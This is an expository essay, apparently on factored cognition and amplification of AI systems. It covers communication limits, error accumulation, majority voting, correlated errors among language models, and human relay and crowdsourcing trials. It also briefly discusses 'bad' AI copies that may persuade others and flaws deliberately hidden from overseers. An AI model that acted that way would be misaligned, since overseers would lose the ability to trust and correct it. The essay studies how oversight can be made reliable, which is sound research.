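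Factored cognition makes this kind of self-knowledge harder because its workers see little of the wider task. The worker in the iron trial who correctly answered that the two tablets looked alike had no reason to report an exception. In Garicano's hierarchy, problems arrive at the bottom and go up to people who know more, while in a decomposition tree the question starts at the top and goes down. If all the workers are copies of one model, a superior can help with an exception only by having more context or more time.

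### Vocabularies that suit one unit

Answering a question takes less time when both sides share a precise vocabulary. In 2007, Crémer, Garicano and Prat defined a shared vocabulary, or code, as a way of sorting all possible problems into a limited number of words. A precise word covers few problems, which leaves the listener less to work out. A good code therefore has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems.

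In the simplified version that Garicano and Prat give, a salesman uses one of two words to describe each customer's problem to an engineer. Suppose the problems are numbered from 0 to 100 and, in unit A, a problem's frequency is proportional to its number, so problem 80 is twice as common as problem 40. If the two words divide the range at 50, the engineer always has 50 numbers to search. The best division for unit A is at about 61, which makes the word for high numbers more precise and reduces the average search to about 47. Unit B has the opposite pattern, with mostly low-numbered problems, so its best division is at about 39. If unit B used unit A's code, its average search would be about 57, longer than the 50 it would have under a common code that divides the range at 50 and suits neither unit perfectly.

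Each unit therefore works faster with its own code, but then a salesman from A can't pass a customer to an engineer in B. A common code is worth having if the units often need each other's help. Suppose that an engineer can serve only one customer per period, a solved problem earns 1, searching the whole range would cost 1.5, and each unit gets two customers as often as it gets none. Sharing customers is then worth the loss of precision only if each unit has two customers more than about a third of the time. The firm can also hire a translator who knows both codes and stands above the units. Garicano and Prat find that this hierarchy does best when communication is expensive, and that a common code is favoured when communication is cheap.

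The reply "91 and 64" is itself in code. It is short because the worker who asked knows which table the numbers come from and which group comes first. Anyone else in the tree would need that context to understand the reply, and adding it makes the message longer.

### When no short summary is enough

A better code shortens typical messages, but for some questions no code can shorten every message. Andrew Yao founded the study of such limits, called communication complexity, in 1979. The field studies problems in which the information needed to answer a question is divided among several people, who agree in advance on a procedure for exchanging messages. The communication complexity of the question is the number of bits (yes-or-no signals) that the best procedure needs in the worst case. This number excludes thinking time, so the limits apply to workers of any intelligence.

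Suppose two people want to know whether they share a free day in the next n days. Each sends one summary of their own calendar to an assistant, who must always answer correctly. Suppose also that two different calendars would lead the first person to send the same summary. Because the calendars differ, some day is free in one and busy in the other. If the second person is free only on that day, the right answer depends on which calendar the first person has, but the assistant receives the same two summaries in both cases and must get one wrong. So every calendar needs its own summary, and telling all 2ⁿ possible calendars apart takes n bits, as many as sending the calendar itself.

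A conversation doesn't remove the limit. There are 2ⁿ cases in which one person is free exactly when the other is busy, so the right answer is always no. If two of these cases led to the same conversation, the first person from one case and the second person from the other would also have that conversation, because each reply depends only on the speaker's own calendar and what has been said so far. At least one of the two such mixed pairs has a shared free day, so the conversation would end in a wrong answer. The 2ⁿ cases therefore need 2ⁿ different conversations, and the longest must take at least n bits. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger later proved that the length still grows in proportion to n even if the two people may toss coins and make occasional errors.

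By contrast, if the question is how many free days the two people have in total, each can report a count. The count takes 9 bits for a year and 20 bits for a million days, because its length grows with the logarithm of the number of days. Finding a shared free day may take a million bits for a million-day calendar. A count is enough for the total because the total depends on nothing else in the calendar. Addition is also associative, so the counts can be added in any grouping.

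These are worst cases, and ordinary calendars are usually much easier. If two people are each free on a random half of the days, one can name free days until the other accepts, which takes two suggestions on average. Scheduling is hard when shared free days are rare and neither person knows where to look for them. Garicano and Prat describe a related result by Ilya Segal from 1995. Two people who want the same thing must choose one action from a long list, and an action is good only if both have favourable information about it. If their information is independent and good actions become rarer as the list grows, then unless they exchange an enormous amount of information, they do hardly better than if one person gave an order. They can avoid this problem if they already know where good actions are likely to be, or share a language for describing them.

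A long contract raises the same problem. Suppose two workers each read half of it, and their manager wants to know whether any clause in one half contradicts a clause in the other. If almost any detail could cause a contradiction, a summary that always lets the manager find one must be about as long as the half it describes. Lawyers do better in practice because they know which kinds of clause tend to conflict. Researchers have to measure how much language models lose through summaries of ordinary material.

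The limit also depends on how the manager divides the task. In the calendar problem, each worker had one person's calendar. If the workers can open both, the manager can divide the task by date instead. Each worker at the bottom checks a single day in both calendars and reports yes or no, and each manager reports yes if any subordinate did. One-bit answers then replace long summaries, although the tree needs n workers at the bottom. Dividing the contract this way requires a worker for every pair of clauses, which means 44,850 workers for 300 clauses. If a contradiction can involve three clauses at once, there are about 4.5 million combinations to check.

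### What an error-free tree could compute

If the number of workers doesn't matter, a tree of this kind can do a great deal. Computer scientists classify problems by the resources they require, and the class PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the program takes. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

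In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved a result of this kind for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. If both systems argue perfectly, a judge whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size can settle any question in PSPACE. Evan Hubinger showed in 2020 that amplification can settle the same class of questions when its workers exchange ordinary messages.

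The construction for a tree resembles the shuffle puzzle from the 2018 amplification experiments. Take a program that uses 100 bits of memory, enough for about twelve letters of text. It can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it must stop or repeat itself. The top worker has to find what the memory will contain at the end, so it asks one subordinate what it will contain halfway through. It gives the reply to a second subordinate and asks what the memory will contain after the other half. Each subordinate divides its own half in the same way. After 100 levels, each worker at the bottom carries out only one step. No message contains more than 100 bits of memory contents and a short instruction, and no worker needs to understand the program.

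However, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ workers at the bottom, or about 10³⁰. They can't work in parallel, because each step depends on the one before it, so at a billion steps a second the calculation would take about 40 trillion years. The workers could save time by trying every possible halfway state at once, but 100 bits of memory allow 2¹⁰⁰ such states, so this would also require an impossible number of workers. In debate, the judge avoids this work by following only one line of argument, but the debaters must already be able to find the perfect reply.

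Pointers raise the theoretical limit further because they let the tree as a whole use unlimited memory. Hubinger showed that HCH with pointers can in theory solve every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some program is certain to answer eventually, even if that takes longer than PSPACE allows.

Distillation is meant to avoid running the full tree, but a trained model does only limited computation before it replies. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE cannot be solved quickly in every case. If they are right, no amount of training will let a fast model match the perfect tree on all of them. The PSPACE result therefore describes the answers that training aims at, but doesn't show that a model can learn to produce them. It also requires every worker to be right every time, since one wrong halfway state can spoil every later step.

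## How errors accumulate and what redundancy can repair

Real workers make mistakes, and in a long task even rare ones matter. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

### When every step has to succeed

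Anchan and Sen (2026) state in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that this product rule assumes steps fail independently and the task needs every step to succeed. The calculation above also assumes that nobody notices and repairs a failure. The 37% figure depends heavily on all three assumptions.

Failures often cluster. Suppose one task in ten is so difficult that its steps fail 10% of the time, while steps in the other tasks never fail. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but about 90% of tasks now succeed because all the failures fall on the difficult ones. Clustering therefore helps a chain of steps, although it makes voting less useful.

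Repair can also make a task more likely to succeed. Suppose a checker catches 90% of failures and the worker retries each caught step once, with the same 1% chance of failing. By Anchan and Sen's formula, each step then fails about 0.11% of the time, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. If the checker shares the worker's blind spot in half of all cases, it catches only 45% of failures, and the task succeeds about 57% of the time.

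Finally, in some trees the answer doesn't depend on every branch. Suppose the 100 steps are divided into ten branches of ten steps, and each branch succeeds about 90% of the time. If the answer requires all ten branches, the chance of success is still 37%. If any eight are enough, it is 94%, and if one is enough, failure is almost impossible. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) points out that a mistake in a branch the answer doesn't use does no harm, whereas errors that enter the top worker's context stay there.

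Even when a tree needs only one worker to succeed, it must have a way to tell a real success from a false one. The earlier contract example assigns a worker to each of 44,850 pairs of clauses, and a single report of a contradiction decides the answer. If workers report a contradiction in 0.1% of consistent pairs, a contract with no contradictions produces about 45 false alarms, and the top worker gets the wrong answer.

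### Control loss between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, applied a similar product to the levels of a company. If each subordinate effectively carries out the same fraction α of a superior's intentions, and nobody corrects the losses, a hierarchy with n levels carries out αⁿ⁻¹ of what the top manager intended. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give an example in which 90% of instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, so the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions intact.

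Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced a story or drawing for the next. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's sketch, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. The participants often believed they had passed on everything important.

A firm with 10,000 front-line workers, matching the 10,000 documents in the earlier tree, has five levels if the span is 10. If α is 0.9, control is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A span of 100 gives three levels and control of 81%, but leaves each manager less time per subordinate. If that lowers α below 0.81, the flatter firm has less control than the taller one. Adding a level with a span of 10 also multiplies the front-line workforce by ten but its useful output by only nine, so each unit of useful output needs about 11% more front-line labour. Williamson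 concluded that this eventually limits the size of the firm.

The loss occurs even if everyone shares the top manager's goals, so it is relevant to the teams of the previous section. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz disputed the limit on size in 1978, arguing that it depends on how supervision works and disappears if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this objection. Even if the objection holds, it concerns effort, and a worker who tries hard can still misunderstand an instruction.

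A more serious difficulty in applying the formula to AI workers is that α depends on the message. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, but software can copy "91 and 64" any number of times without error. Passing a pointer likewise keeps a whole document intact. Control loss remains wherever a worker has to rephrase, select or interpret.

### Screeners who must agree

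The structure of a hierarchy also determines which mistakes it makes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied organisations whose members screen projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. They called an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs the approval of successive screeners, and a polyarchy if any one screener can approve it.

Suppose each screener accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and the screeners err independently. The table adds a committee of three that decides by majority.

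| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two can approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

Adding a second screener reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Whether it is better to require both approvals or only one depends on the projects. If accepting a good project gains as much as accepting a bad one loses, requiring both is better when fewer than about 57% of projects are good, and requiring only one is better above that. Researchers have since looked for these effects in mutual funds.

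The committee of three improves on a single screener in both columns. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weigh such groups' gain in accuracy against the extra working hours and delay. A designer who wants a tree of AI workers to catch dangerous code can let any one reviewer block it and accept more false alarms. But the second reviewer adds nothing under either rule if it always gives the same verdict as the first.

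### Reliable results from unreliable parts

A long computation can stay reliable even if every part of the machine sometimes fails, as von Neumann (1952) showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Without correction, errors eventually erase the signal. If a yes-or-no message passes through 100 relays and each reverses it 1% of the time, the final message is correct only 57% of the time, and with more relays this falls towards 50%.

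Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of each calculation and feed the results into a component that outputs the majority. The majority component can fail too. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the component itself fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each component fails 1% of the time (ε = 1%), an error rate of 10% falls to 3.7% after one majority vote, 1.4% after two and 1.1% after three, before settling just above 1%. It can't fall below 1% because the last component can always fail. Likewise, a task tree's final answer is no more reliable than the worker who writes it. Von Neumann got around this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines and reading the bundle as a whole, so that no single component decides the outcome.

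If ε is one sixth or more, the output of the majority component is always less reliable than its inputs (assuming these are right more than half the time), and repeated votes drive the error rate up to 50%. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended this threshold to components with any odd number of inputs k. It is

1/2 − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C)

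where C is the number of ways to choose half of k − 1 items. For 3, 5 and 9 inputs, the threshold is about 16.7%, 23.3% and 29.7%. The proof covers formulas, which are circuits where each component passes its result to only one other, just as each worker in a tree reports to one manager. Below the threshold, a suitable formula can compute any yes-or-no function with an error rate that stays under some fixed level below one half. At or above it, no design can do this for all functions.

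These thresholds are less generous than they sound. Many workers are right more than 84% of the time, but "reliable" here means only better than a coin toss by a fixed margin. When parts fail 8% of the time, von Neumann's repeated votes settle at an error rate of about 10%. His general construction guaranteed success only for failure rates below 0.73%. It also needed about three times as many components for each additional level, or about 59,000 times as many for ten levels, and he called it impractical.

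The correction works only under von Neumann's two conditions, that the inputs fail independently and that they are all the same when nothing has gone wrong. Three workers who read the dropout table in the iron trial meet the second condition. If two report "91 and 64" and one reports "91 and 46", the majority is probably right. The three reports that reach the top worker don't meet this condition, because they answer different questions. If the report on dropouts is wrong, correct reports on the treatment and on chance can't outvote it. In such cases the errors add up to as much as ε + 3η at each component.

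Redundancy therefore requires several workers on every subtask. If three independent workers do each of the 100 steps and vote, a step fails about 0.03% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 97% of the time for three times the work. Anchan and Sen calculate that in a chain of a million steps, like the puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve with a vote at each step, each vote and each handoff can fail only about once in a million times.

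A tree of AI workers can avoid von Neumann's threefold increase in work per level if ordinary software counts the votes and every copy of a manager receives the same winning answers. This works only if the copies ask the same subquestions. If each copy splits the question differently, each needs its own subordinates, and the work triples again at every level. Voting also can't make up for a question that no copy asked. For example, if none of them asks whether iron darkened the participants' stools, more votes on the other subquestions won't reveal whether it did.

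### Votes with a shared cause of error

If three workers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting helps less when there are shared failures, which are errors that several workers make together because of a common cause. If all three workers give one shared answer in a fifth of cases, and that answer is wrong 10% of the time, a vote can't correct those errors, and they add 2 percentage points to the overall error rate. The remaining four fifths of cases add 0.8 × 2.8%, for a total of about 4.2%.

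| Workers voting | Errors independent | A fifth of cases shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 2% |

In Anchan and Sen's Theorem 5, as more workers vote, the error rate of the vote approaches ρε, where ε is each worker's error rate and ρ is the share of cases in which the workers have a common answer. In the 100-step task, if ρ is one fifth, using three workers per step raises the chance of success from 37% to about 80%. An unlimited number would raise it only to 82%.

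The theorem also covers more general kinds of dependence. Each question has its own probability that a worker gets it wrong, and a large vote fails on exactly the questions where this probability exceeds one half. The average correlation between workers doesn't determine how many such questions there are. The correlation of 0.2 in the example above would also arise if workers erred 28% of the time on about a third of questions and never on the rest, and then enough votes would remove every error. It would also arise if workers erred slightly more than half the time on a tenth of questions and about 5.5% of the time on the others, but a large vote would then still be wrong 10% of the time. Anchan and Sen's bounds for these figures run from 0% to 10%.

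Engineers often convert N votes with correlation ρ into an effective number of independent votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which covers repeated runs of a model in a mathematics competition, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 votes. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. But the effective number measures how much the share of votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. At a correlation of 0.2, unlimited votes count as five, and five independent workers with 10% error would fail 0.9% of the time, less than half the 2% floor in the table.

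Collecting the votes through a hierarchy loses a little more accuracy. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a supervisor who counts nine votes with one who hears from three team leads, each reporting the majority of three votes. If each vote has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the first supervisor is wrong 0.09% of the time and the second 0.23%, because four wrong votes can win if two fall in each of two teams. The leads can avoid this loss by reporting their vote counts instead. But if there is also a 2% chance that all nine workers fail together, the error rates are 2.1% and 2.2%, so the shape of the hierarchy makes little difference.

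Shared errors also affect how many approvals to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose thresholds when false acceptances and false rejections are not equally harmful. The best threshold can differ from the one a designer would choose by assuming independent errors.

### How far language models err together

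Repeated runs of one model can give almost identical results. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of individual people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Llama for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one made no detectable difference to the error rate for the worst-served group.

The same wrong plan can also win repeatedly. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined cases in which a model had produced a correct plan but a wrong one won the vote. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again on another run in 24 of 25 cases. Generating plans a different way produced the same wrong winner in 14 of 15 shared cases. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the two methods chose the same wrong winner in only 5 of 22 cases, so changing the method sometimes helps. *Model Capability Dominates*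 concludes that giving each run a different strategy, such as working backwards, failed to make the errors more varied.

Different models also make many of the same errors. On four-option questions, two models that choose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement than chance. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98% of questions.

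Voting is more likely to fail when workers make the same mistake, because different wrong answers split the vote. If six of ten workers are wrong but each gives a different answer, the correct answer still wins with four votes.

Panels of judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on judging how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges, with the last four adding only 0.22 of that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, including GPT-4o, against 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from separate research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

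An obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models. They measured false agreement, the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation of their errors. With simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose slightly. The formula shows why lowering the correlation has a limited effect. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error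 rate to 15% at the original correlation would reduce it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth. In a comparison of the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were.

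Even larger pools leave some questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a pool, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2%. A vote over such a pool can be right at most about 95% of the time, because it can only select an answer that some model gave. In a decomposition tree, this limit applies to each subquestion put to a vote, but not to the original question, because the tree can assemble an answer that no model gave when asked directly.

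### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano recognised in 2016 that amplification would multiply errors. If an answer depends on ten copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad copy ruins the result, the answer is bad almost 10% of the time. Distillation then trains the next agent on these answers, and the next round of amplification multiplies the error again. He proposed adding a step called reliability amplification, which turns an agent that usually works into one that fails much less often.

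In the simplest version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure chooses at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, there is about a 3% chance that exactly one is bad and a 0.03% chance that two or more are. The overall failure rate falls to 0.03% if the good copies always recognise good proposals, but the random choice leaves it at 1% if they can't.

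The table shows what happens if each answer depends on ten subanswers and three copies vote on each one. The last column assumes that the copies share a fifth of cases in every round.

| Rounds | No vote | Independent failures | A fifth of cases shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 5.5% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 0.0002% | 16% |

If the copies fail independently, the scheme works as long as the initial failure rate is below about 3.5%. Above that rate, voting can't offset the tenfold increase in failures. If the copies share a fifth of their failures, voting can at best reduce failures to a fifth. Amplification then multiplies them by ten, so they roughly double in every round, however many copies vote. To break even with ten subanswers, the shared fraction would have to be below a tenth.

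Christiano's argument assumes that most copies are good on every question and a few are bad, so a failure comes from drawing a bad copy by chance. This assumption doesn't hold for a model that reliably fails on particular questions. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on some question, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification. Restricting a low-bandwidth overseer to a small set of inputs was meant to address it. Voting may also miss flaws that someone has deliberately hidden in an argument, because these may mislead every copy.

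He also noted ways this differs from voting in ordinary computing. Many questions have several good answers, so good copies may disagree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which proposals are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others may persuade them. On a task with several steps, choosing one copy's first action can commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands, so the copies also need a shared version of the plan. Discussing proposals and plans leaves each copy less time for the question itself.

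Distillation makes independent failures harder to get, because it produces a single network. Three copies of it have the same training and gaps in knowledge, and differ only in sampling randomness and in what is in their context. If they behave like Claude in the voting experiment, which almost always repeated its first vote, asking three copies is little better than asking one.

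## Experiments with people working on divided tasks

In most of the formal models so far, a worker can use a report as soon as it arrives, or after a fixed delay. Real people also have to work out what the report means and what to do next. Experiments give some idea of how long this takes and how often it goes wrong.

### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and others at Ought ran a relay in which each programmer had ten minutes to work on a problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, the first player made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none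 of the earlier work took over both.

The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. Most of the problems got too little attention for this to be a clear failure. Ought counted 281 turns at the time, or about seven per problem, which add up to 70 minutes. One person would have needed longer than that for the hardest problems, so even a relay half as efficient as one person would have left many of them unfinished. Goldhaber and colleagues thought a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person, but had not compared the two rigorously.

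Some relays went well. On one problem, three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. The longest relay had 41 players, who were counting the numbers that contain every digit and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept a record of the digits each number contained, and one faulty line marked the first digit as missing. The error was still there when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too short to understand a large program and find the bug. Ought noted that players who didn't know each other had little reason to trust earlier code, and found that it helped when they wrote tests for each part.

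One of the players later said that some turns began with ten pages of notes and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the notes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

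The length of a turn matters because each handover takes time, however long the turn is. Suppose a player spends five minutes reading notes and three minutes writing them. A ten-minute turn then leaves two minutes for the problem, so an hour's work takes 30 turns, or five hours. A thirty-minute turn leaves 22 minutes, so the same work takes three turns. In practice, handovers take longer as the notes grow, until somebody tidies them. Some relay players spent their turns doing that.

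Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification experiments, had proposed the relay for a harder puzzle: finding the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. Shlegeris was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours. Before anyone had played, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players taking ten-minute turns. Shah argued that explaining a half-solved problem is hard even between two copies of the same person. A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible, perhaps because the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes and solve it alone.

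Shah later said that the results had matched these expectations. They fit the general pattern, but all the relays together lasted 48 hours, so they could not test a forecast of 250 hours for one problem. Shah had also warned that the forecast didn't properly allow for the strategies that teams might develop. Most players had little time to develop any. According to Ought, players usually needed several attempts to learn that they should make a small contribution and leave the next person in a better position.

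Goldhaber concluded that the experiment provided little evidence about factored cognition as a whole, because the difficulties could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Some players could not have solved the problems alone. The relay was also a chain in which everyone could read the full problem, whereas factored cognition requires subtasks that people can understand without seeing the full problem.

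Ought tested such subtasks separately, using software called Mosaic that arranged them in a tree. It held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, usually allowing 90 seconds per workspace. These were the trials in which reading questions took roughly twelve times as long as one person would have needed. The short time limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting message length, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It also planned to have some participants with full background information answer the less interesting subquestions directly, so the others could spend their time on the doubtful ones. Ought tentatively judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It later tested whether people could judge long arguments in parts.

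### Crowd workers who plan the division

Researchers had been dividing work among strangers for years on online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for a few cents each. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) cites an estimate that about 30% of crowd workers' outputs are low quality, and notes that small changes in instructions affect the answers.

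Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented in 2012, came close to recursive decomposition. A worker judged whether a task was simple enough to do for a set price. If not, the worker divided it into steps, and other workers did the same with each step until the pieces were small enough to solve. Further workers combined the solutions. Kulkarni and colleagues found that crowds planning by themselves were only partly successful, but that results improved substantially when the person who had requested the work could watch the plan develop and correct it. That person knew the purpose of the whole task, which the workers dividing a single step often did not.

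In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried a more fixed arrangement, called CrowdForge, on encyclopedia articles about New York City. One worker wrote an outline. For each heading, several workers each submitted one fact, and another worker turned the facts into a paragraph. Software then joined the paragraphs. On average, the five articles made this way each took 36 small tasks and cost $3.26. For comparison, eight workers each wrote an article alone for $3.05.

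Other crowd workers rated the group articles 4.01 out of 5, the individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia article 3.95. The group articles were also longer and varied less in quality. However, the comparison held pay constant but not time, and few people will research and write a good article for three dollars, so the gain may have come partly from getting more effort for the same money. Kittur and colleagues also had a group compile a table comparing cars, which took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. They offered individual workers more than that to compile the table, but nobody completed it.

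The article was easy to divide because a section on the city's history depends little on one about getting around. It could also survive some bad contributions. If all 36 tasks had to be done well and each had an independent 30% chance of failing, only about three articles in a million would succeed. A poor outline does more damage than a poor fact about ethnic diversity, because it spoils everything that follows rather than one sentence. This happened to one of the five articles.

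Kittur and colleagues looked for a way to protect that step. They asked 20 workers to outline an article on an oil spill, then asked 20 others to each combine the best elements of three outlines. When raters compared an original with a combined outline, they chose the combined one 61% of the time. Combining outlines can use good parts of several, whereas a vote can only select one, but it requires a worker to read all three.

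In a harder test, workers had to turn a scientific paper on popularity in an artificial music market into a news story. This took 262 contributions, cost about $100, and needed a good deal of planning by the researchers and two professional journalists. On a seven-point scale, experts rated the opening paragraphs between 1.25 and 6.25, and the descriptions of the research between 1.8 and 4.4. No opening or description mentioned one important finding, that the songs' popularity was highly unpredictable. The paper's first author remarked that many professional reporters had missed it too, so dividing the work may not have caused the omission.

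The task trees in all these trials were small. CrowdForge's articles needed only an outline, some facts and paragraphs, and its designers had to specify each stage in advance. A mistake in the outline could spread through only two later stages, far fewer than in the deep trees that amplification assumes.

### Small pieces without a handoff

Crowd experiments usually change both the size of the pieces and the number of people. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) changed only the size of the pieces. Each of 110 participants did one kind of task both whole and in pieces, so nobody had to understand another person's notes.

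One group added ten prices on a receipt, either all at once or by entering a running total after each price. Another sorted seven lines of text, either by dragging them into order or by comparing two at a time. A third transcribed 30 seconds of speech, either whole or in five parts divided at natural pauses. In all three tasks, participants made fewer errors when they worked in pieces. In arithmetic, the share of wrong totals fell from about 10% to about 5%. Across the tasks, 77% of participants preferred working in pieces.

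Arithmetic and sorting took longer when divided into pieces, partly because participants had to write down intermediate results. Transcription did not take significantly longer. Cheng and colleagues suggested that people who received the whole recording may already have been dividing it, since they typically started, paused or stopped it about five times, compared with about ten in the divided version. They also suggested that writing things down reduced participants' mental work, which would explain the lower error rate.

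So small steps can improve accuracy when the worker keeps the context and someone has found a good way to divide the task. The relay players had neither advantage. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that many complex tasks have no obvious way to be divided like this, and that sorting three lines might be easier as one task because a person can hold all three in mind.

### When the plan has to change

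Dividing a task well at the start isn't enough if the right division becomes clear only later. Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied this problem in 2017 by following 22 workers in six online teams building web applications. They examined the teams' chat logs, surveys, activity records and finished work. Each team had a workflow, a fixed sequence of steps with set inputs and outputs.

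The workflows helped people coordinate but prevented the teams from adapting. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a summary on a collaborative learning site, workers could not carry out better alternatives even when they had found them. Since each person could finish a step alone, workers tended to think about that step and not the final product. Teams organised by roles, whose members could talk to each other, were able to change course together.

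Retelny and colleagues concluded that workflows may be fundamentally limited in handling complex work. Six case studies can show how a fixed plan hinders such work, but not how often or how much. A recursive tree is also less rigid than these workflows, because a worker can choose new subquestions after reading the answers to earlier ones. But that worker can revise only one part of the tree. If a programmer at the bottom discovers that the users need a different application, the programmer has to get word to someone who is allowed to change the plan.

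Other researchers tried to give crowds a fuller view of the task. In a system called Mechanical Novel, workers wrote short stories by repeatedly reflecting on the story, choosing a high-level goal for improving it, and breaking that goal into specific edits. This produced better stories than a workflow in which workers improved the text one after another. In a related project, temporary "flash organizations" gave online experts roles in a hierarchy that could be rearranged during the work. They completed projects in product design, software and game production, all of which involve many decisions that depend on one another.

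### Who can talk to whom

In the early 1950s, Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how communication patterns affect groups. In Leavitt's experiment, five students sat behind partitions and passed written messages through slots, some of which the experimenter had blocked. Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols. Each card lacked a different symbol, so exactly one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it.

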